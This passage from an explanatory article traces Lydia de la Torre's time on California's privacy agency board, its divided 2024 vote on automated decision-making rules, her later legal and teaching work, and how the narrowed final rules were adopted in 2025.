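Worthe had the stronger argument. A court asks whether a rule is within the statute, and a rule passed by three votes to two is as valid as one passed unanimously. When California courts interpret a ballot measure, they look for what the voters intended, so its author's private understanding matters little. Opponents could quote Mactaggart's dissent, but that was a reason to persuade him before the final vote, which was at least several months away.

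### Notices, training data and the governor

De la Torre also objected on practical grounds, saying that if the rules covered too much, people would get so many notices that these would become "wallpaper". She compared them to the warning labels about harmful substances that Californians see everywhere and that she no longer reads. Nobody on the board answered her directly, though the draft did let a business combine several notices into one. Labour groups later gave a reason to keep the notices that doesn't depend on most individuals reading them. Bruno O'Neal of the California Nurses Association said that nurses use such notices to organise and to bargain over new technology.

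Her objection to the training opt-out was more original. She distinguished "thinking with data" from "acting with data", and argued that a system built on too little data may be biased. Suppose a lender trains a model on 10,000 past customers, including 200 recent immigrants. If 150 of those immigrants opt out, the model has only 50 to learn from, and its predictions about recent immigrants who apply later will probably be worse.

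Le had supported the training opt-out but was "not wedded to it". He said that one person opting out would hardly affect a large dataset, though millions might, especially if they came mostly from one group. But people could want to keep their information out of a generative AI system for reasons of dignity, and such systems had leaked text from their training data. He wanted public comment on the question.

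The distinction seems to conflict with her praise of the Spanish law she started with for limiting how computers may "think" about people. The two views are compatible if the danger lies in judging a particular person, since training usually looks for patterns across many people. But her distinction does not cover leaks of the kind Le mentioned, which can harm someone before any system has acted on their data.

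Her last objection concerned Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order on AI. A commenter had told the agency that its rules conflicted with the order, and she asked staff for their analysis. Laird said he saw no inconsistency. Le, who had worked with the governor's office to carry out the order, said it dealt mainly with how state agencies use generative AI, while the board's rules were for private businesses. De la Torre acknowledged that she had not read Newsom's order. She had read President Biden's, and thought such orders showed an administration's policy direction even when they bound only the government.

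She then learned that staff had briefed the governor's office on the new draft but had received no comments. She wanted a response before the board went further. Laird promised to ask again but could not make the office reply, and Worthe suspected it might prefer to stay out. This was de la Torre's weakest objection, since she was warning of a conflict with a document she had not read. Her request for the governor's view was reasonable, but the board could seek it while staff prepared the paperwork.

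### Too broad and too narrow

Members of the public then spoke for about an hour. Business groups sided with Mactaggart and de la Torre. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce said the definitions covered even simple algorithms and that the rules would restrict how companies advertise to their own customers. Several speakers repeated the argument that opt-outs from training would make systems more biased. Julian Canete of the California Hispanic Chambers of Commerce praised de la Torre for wanting to coordinate with the governor's office.

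Labour and privacy groups thought the same definition was too narrow. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center feared that employers would exempt themselves by declaring that their software was not a key factor. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out that nobody could challenge such a claim, because a company that made it would not have to disclose the software. She also doubted the value of human appeals, since people tend to accept a system's output even when it is clearly wrong. O'Neal said hospitals call their algorithms advisory, but many nurses risk discipline for not following them.

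Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports described a tenant rejected because screening software had confused her with someone who had a criminal record. The tenant might wait 15 days for a notice and another 45 for the explanation she needed to appeal, and by then her lease could have run out. Karla Ortiz, an artist suing over the use of her work to train image generators, thought even the training opt-out was inadequate, because artists would have to opt out of hundreds of models one at a time.

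Both complaints about the definition could be true. As written, "key factor" covers a great deal of software, but each company decides whether its own software qualifies. Careful businesses would therefore bear most of the cost, while careless ones could ignore the rules with little risk of discovery. Narrowing the definition, as Mactaggart and de la Torre wanted, would have helped careful businesses without making careless ones more likely to comply.

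### The vote

Before the public comments, de la Torre had proposed a two-month delay so that a new subcommittee, including Mactaggart and perhaps Worthe, could settle the scope with staff and seek the governor's view. She could not serve on it because she hoped to step down before then. She argued that staff would otherwise spend months on paperwork they might have to redo. Soltani had said earlier that a change with major economic effects could add about four months.

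Urban objected that a subcommittee would stop the other members from discussing the draft individually with staff. De la Torre had little faith in such discussions after her experience with section 7002. Worthe pointed out that the board had come no closer to agreement in the three months since December. He and Urban both wanted to hear from outsiders, and Urban said that "extra time is not as valuable as extra information". De la Torre's plan would have sought only one new outside opinion, the governor's, and he might not have answered.

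When Urban mentioned the years that de la Torre and Le had spent on the text, de la Torre replied that it was a staff draft that the subcommittee had never approved. This was consistent with what she had said in December about the ADMT rules, but it was a less complete account of the risk assessment rules, which began as her subcommittee's draft and which she had presented herself. Staff had also made several changes of the kind she had asked for, narrowing the definition of ADMT, shortening the filings and dropping the yearly resubmission of unchanged assessments. They had clarified educational "opportunity" too, but by including admissions, which she had not expected to count. The draft had mostly improved by her December standards, so the text alone does not explain her vote.

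She also seems to have opposed the package because the board was not unanimous. Members voted in alphabetical order, so she would have to go first. She said her vote depended on what the others would do, and asked them how they were leaning. After Mactaggart said he would not support the package, she said she was inclined to oppose it too. Piedmont Exedra's *Large California companies will soon face new rules* also reported that she was not comfortable going ahead without unanimity.

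In a closing statement, she said she was about to vote against something she had worked on for three years. She had listened to the advocates, and mentioned EPIC and the artists in particular, but she did not believe the agency had the power to address everything they had raised. She warned that if it overreached, it could "lose not only the rules, but potentially the delegation" from the voters. She wanted the agency to succeed within narrow limits first and then ask the legislature for more power. The strategy was coherent, but she overstated the danger. A court can strike down rules and read the agency's powers narrowly, but it would not normally take those powers away.

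Mactaggart had asked for separate votes because he supported the updates to the existing regulations. The updates passed 5–0. The ADMT and risk-assessment rules passed 3–2, with Urban, Le and Worthe in favour and de la Torre and Mactaggart against. Consumer Watchdog's *Are Draft AI Regs Too Strong or Too Weak?* described the agency as more divided than at any time in its short history and noted that Mactaggart was now resisting rules made under his own ballot measure.

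The board split over whether to begin the paperwork, as Inside Privacy's *California Privacy Protection Agency Takes Next Step on New Automated Decision-Making Regulations* (2024) emphasised. It started formal rulemaking only at a later meeting, by a vote of 4 to 1, according to IAPP's *CPPA to initiate formal ADMT rulemaking process*.

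## Departure, later work and the fate of the rules, 2024 to 2026

### Leaving the board

De la Torre announced on 12 January 2024 that she would step down from the board that year, Brice (2024) reported for the news service MLex in *Lydia de la Torre stepping down from California privacy agency board*. The board voted on the automated-decision rules eight weeks later, on 8 March.

*Outgoing CPPA Board Member Discusses Rulemaking and Looming Privacy Issues*, an interview with her in Cybersecurity Law Report, opens by saying that she resigned "following her vote against the regulations". She did resign after the vote, but she had announced her decision before it, so the vote cannot have caused that decision. The disagreements behind the vote may have influenced her, since she had long argued with staff over section 7002 and had criticised the ADMT draft in December 2023, but the dates alone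 cannot show that they did.

De la Torre probably left the board in March 2024. Santa Clara Law and Squire Patton Boggs both give that month, and IAPP's *New member of the CPPA Board appointed* refers to a three-year term that "ended in March". Board members have no fixed term, so this presumably means the three years since her appointment in March 2021. The Senate Rules Committee gave her seat to Drew Liebert, a lawyer who had been chief of staff to the Senate majority leader.

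Her former colleagues formally thanked her on 4 October 2024. In CPPA's *Resolution* (2024) they called her advice on European data law "indispensable" and credited her with helping to shape the agency's proposed regulations. They did not mention that she had voted against some of those regulations, but ceremonial resolutions rarely dwell on disagreements.

### Practice and teaching

In September 2024 de la Torre returned to Squire Patton Boggs as of counsel, the post she had given up in 2021. The firm now advertises that she "helped craft California's regulations". Under Proposition 24, former board members may not take payment to represent anyone in a matter before the agency in order to influence it for two years after leaving, though they may advise companies on how to comply.

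She also kept Golden Data Law, which now offers expert-witness services too, according to Santa Clara Law. De la Torre leads this work, from written opinions during the exchange of evidence to testimony at trial.

Her teaching has moved towards AI. She has taught privacy, data protection and AI at UC Davis since 2022, and has also taught comparative privacy law at UC Law San Francisco. She is a senior lecturer at Santa Clara. In spring 2026, *Latest Updates, Insights & Stories*, from the university's Datta Center for High Tech Law, listed AI Governance, a recently added course that she teaches with Linsey Krolik. The course covers how companies, governments and international bodies oversee AI, including questions of bias, privacy and misuse.

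In June 2024 she became a founding member of the leadership council of the AI centre at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank in Washington. She also writes a newsletter on American, European and global privacy law. *The de la Torre Review*, the newsletter's listing on the publishing platform Ghost, describes her as Santa Clara's Director of Privacy Initiatives, a title that does not appear on her faculty page.

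The evidence that she still holds these posts in late 2026 is strongest for Squire Patton Boggs, which still had her as of counsel in July. Santa Clara Law's *Privacy Law Certificate Courses Fall 2026* does not list her, but it covers only one certificate in one term, so it does not show that she has stopped teaching there. The evidence is weakest for UC Law San Francisco, whose page about her describes her work at Squire Patton Boggs as a past job and so probably dates from before September 2024.

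### Opt-outs that work

Since leaving the board, she has written mainly for Privacy World, Squire Patton Boggs's blog. She shares the byline with colleagues, and the posts partly advertise the firm, so they are weaker evidence of her own views than her speeches on the board.

The fullest of them, Privacy World's *CalPrivacy Update* (March 2026), argues that a correct privacy policy and a visible opt-out link no longer satisfy California's regulators, who now check whether opting out actually stops the flow of data. Its main evidence is a $2.75 million settlement between the state's Attorney General and a media company, the largest under the CCPA at the time. The company's opt-outs did not work across all its services and devices. For example, if a viewer logs in on her phone and tells a streaming company to stop selling her data, the company must also stop on her television when it recognises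 the same account there.

Two weeks after that settlement, the agency announced its own $1.1 million settlement, which requires the company to test its opt-outs at least quarterly. It then acted against a car manufacturer that required people to confirm their email address before it would honour an opt-out. Email confirmation was a standard step in a leading brand of compliance software, so many other companies were probably requiring it too.

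The article also warns that ready-made cookie banners are not enough, because they were designed for European obligations that differ greatly from American ones. De la Torre gave much the same warning in her 2018 guide.

The article also discusses private lawsuits. In *Shah v. MyFitnessPal*, a case about tracking that allegedly continued after users rejected cookies, a federal court suggested that the CCPA can shape what privacy people reasonably expect, even where it gives them no right to sue. People could then bring ordinary privacy claims when a company's opt-out doesn't work, which could restore part of the broad right to sue that de la Torre opposed in 2018.

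The CCPA requires the agency to appoint a Chief Privacy Auditor, one of only two posts the act names. In July 2023, while de la Torre was on the board, it let the executive director make the appointment. The agency did not fill the post until February 2026, when it appointed Sabrina Boyson Ross, a former privacy and AI policy director at Meta. Privacy World attributes the delay to the agency's early priorities and treats the appointment as a sign that the agency has matured.

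The article ends with an offer of the firm's audits, which attorney-client privilege would help keep confidential. The firm therefore gains if readers are worried, but the settlements are real and support the main argument.

Other posts deal with the new regulations. According to a review of 2025 listed on her Privacy World author page, 20 state consumer privacy laws were due to be in effect by January 2026, and states were expected to keep setting the rules unless Congress overrode them. In March 2025 she spoke at Santa Clara on a panel about reconciling AI innovation with the GDPR, according to Santa Clara Law.

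### From the March draft to adoption

The board voted 4 to 1 on 8 November 2024 to open formal rulemaking. Only Mactaggart was opposed, and the member in de la Torre's old seat now voted in favour. Mactaggart still thought the definition of ADMT was too broad. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, he also objected that any use of ADMT would require a risk assessment, which he expected to swamp the agency with paperwork and make enforcement ineffective. That objection was more practical than de la Torre's in March, which was mostly about the agency's legal powers.

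By then, de la Torre was reporting on the board from outside. In *Navigating California's Evolving Privacy Landscape*, she, Friel and Berthiaume told clients about the vote and Ashkan Soltani's surprise resignation as executive director at the same meeting. They also noted Urban's reminder that formal rulemaking would let staff respond to critics and revise the text.

The comment period ran until 19 February 2025. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in its comment that the agency was turning a privacy law into "excessive AI regulation" and that the definition caught low-risk tools (ITIF, 2025). In *California Privacy Protection Agency's Overreach Will Drive Up Costs & Stifle Innovation*, the state's chamber of commerce put the cost at $14 billion and job losses at more than 100,000 over ten years, attributing both figures to the agency's own estimates.

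The board reconsidered the definition in April 2025, when Mactaggart called for a pause. Later that month, Governor Newsom wrote to the board, warning of the cost and urging it to stay within its mandate. De la Torre had asked for his view 13 months earlier, and his letter supported her position.

In May the agency published a much narrower draft. A group of organisations and individuals responded in EPIC's *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking on Risk Assessment, Cybersecurity* that they were "deeply disappointed at the substantial weakening". The board adopted the rules unanimously on 24 July 2025, according to Perkins Coie's *CPPA Approves Cybersecurity, Automated Decisionmaking, and Risk Assessment Regulations*. The Office of Administrative Law approved them that September, and they took effect on 1 January 2026.

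### What the final rules changed

The final rules keep the structure of the March 2024 draft but apply it to far fewer uses of software.

| Subject | Draft of March 2024 | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of ADMT | Software that makes a decision, replaces a human or is a key factor in a human's decision | Software that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it |
| Significant decisions | Notice, explanation and opt-out, with exceptions | Notice, explanation and opt-out, with exceptions |
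| Behavioural advertising | Opt-out without exceptions, and a risk assessment | No ADMT opt-out; a risk assessment if the business sells or shares the data |
| Training | Opt-out without exceptions, and a risk assessment | No opt-out; a risk assessment for some kinds of system |
| Risks greater than benefits | The business may not go ahead | Preventing or restricting such uses is the stated goal of the assessment |

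Under the final text, software "substantially replaces" a human when a business uses the software's output to make a decision without human involvement. A person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

The rules as they stood in March 2024 would have covered the property company that scores applicants for its flats if its letting managers relied mainly on the score. The final rules do not cover it if the managers understand the score, also read the application and can overrule the result. If the managers approve everyone above 70 points, the company is using ADMT and has to tell applicants, explain its decisions on request and offer an opt-out or an appeal to a human.

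This is fairer to careful companies, since it rewards them for giving a person real control. But it does not solve the problem that Hayley Tsukayama and Annette Bernhardt raised in March 2024, because a company still judges for itself whether its managers' involvement is genuine. An investigator can at least check the three conditions, for example by looking at how often managers overrule the score.

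The list of significant decisions is also shorter. *Calif. Automation Rules Highlight Insurance AI Challenges* (Gross, 2026) summarises it as covering finance and lending, housing, education, employment, pay and healthcare. Insurance was on the list in December 2023 but no longer is.

Behavioural advertising is again governed mostly by the older rules on selling data and sharing it for advertising across websites. Californians did not gain a right to stop a shop from choosing its own adverts based on what they had looked at in its online store. Business groups had raised this use in their complaints in March 2024.

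On training, the rules come close to de la Torre's distinction between "thinking with data" and "acting with data". People cannot use the rules to keep their data out of a training set, but they may be able to opt out when a business uses the finished system to make a decision about them. A business must still assess the risks before it uses personal data to train a system for significant decisions, or one that recognises faces or emotions.

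She had left more than a year before the agency made these changes, and business groups had used the same argument about biased training data. Mactaggart, the governor and the industry were also all pressing for a narrower text in 2025, so the changes can't be credited to her. The final vote was unanimous, as she had wanted, but only after the public comments and the revisions that followed.

The duties take effect in stages. According to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), businesses that use ADMT for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027, more than six years after voters approved Proposition 24. Since January 2026, a business has had to complete a risk assessment before it starts a risky new use of data, and it has until the end of 2027 to assess uses already under way, as the National Law Review explains. The first risk assessment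 filings are due by 1 April 2028. The largest companies must complete a cybersecurity audit by the same date, and smaller ones have until 2029 or 2030.

### The threat of a lawsuit

De la Torre had predicted that businesses would sue the agency for exceeding its powers, and they kept threatening to do so. At the April 2025 meeting, a board member said that industry and public comments had warned of such a suit, according to Daily Journal's *California Privacy Board warned of lawsuits over ADMT rules* (2025).

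The chamber of commerce had already sued the agency over the timing of its regulations. In 2023 it complained that the agency had missed its deadline for a complete set of regulations and asked for more time before enforcement began. CalChamber (2023) said it was "simply asking" the court to hold the agency to the timetable that voters had approved. A trial judge delayed enforcement of the first regulations, but an appeal court reversed that decision in February 2024. By 1 March, a week before de la Torre's vote, CalChamber (2024) was seeking review in the state Supreme Court. The chamber's willingness to sue made her warning credible, although the case did not test whether the agency could regulate automated decisions.

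The Office of Administrative Law considers whether an agency has the authority to make its rules, so its approval is evidence against the critics. But courts can disagree with the office, and the text it approved was much narrower than the March 2024 draft that de la Torre had voted against. The approval therefore cannot show whether she was right about that draft.

The narrower text is easier to defend, because a rule about decisions made without real human involvement is close to the centre of what Proposition 24 required the agency to regulate. In February 2026, National Law Review's *California's ADMT Regulations* (2026) advised large companies to change their operations well before the 2027 deadline. Opponents could still challenge the rules, because California lets people affected by a regulation ask a court to rule on its validity after it takes effect.

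A federal law could do more damage than a lawsuit, because it could override the CCPA itself as well as the rules made under it. In November 2025 the agency opposed new federal efforts to block state AI laws, citing its ADMT rules as an example of the protection Californians might lose (CalPrivacy, 2025). More federal privacy bills appeared in 2026. That May the new executive director, Tom Kemp, was preparing to lobby in Washington against preemption, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Agency Girds for Fight Over Federal Data Privacy Bill* (2026).
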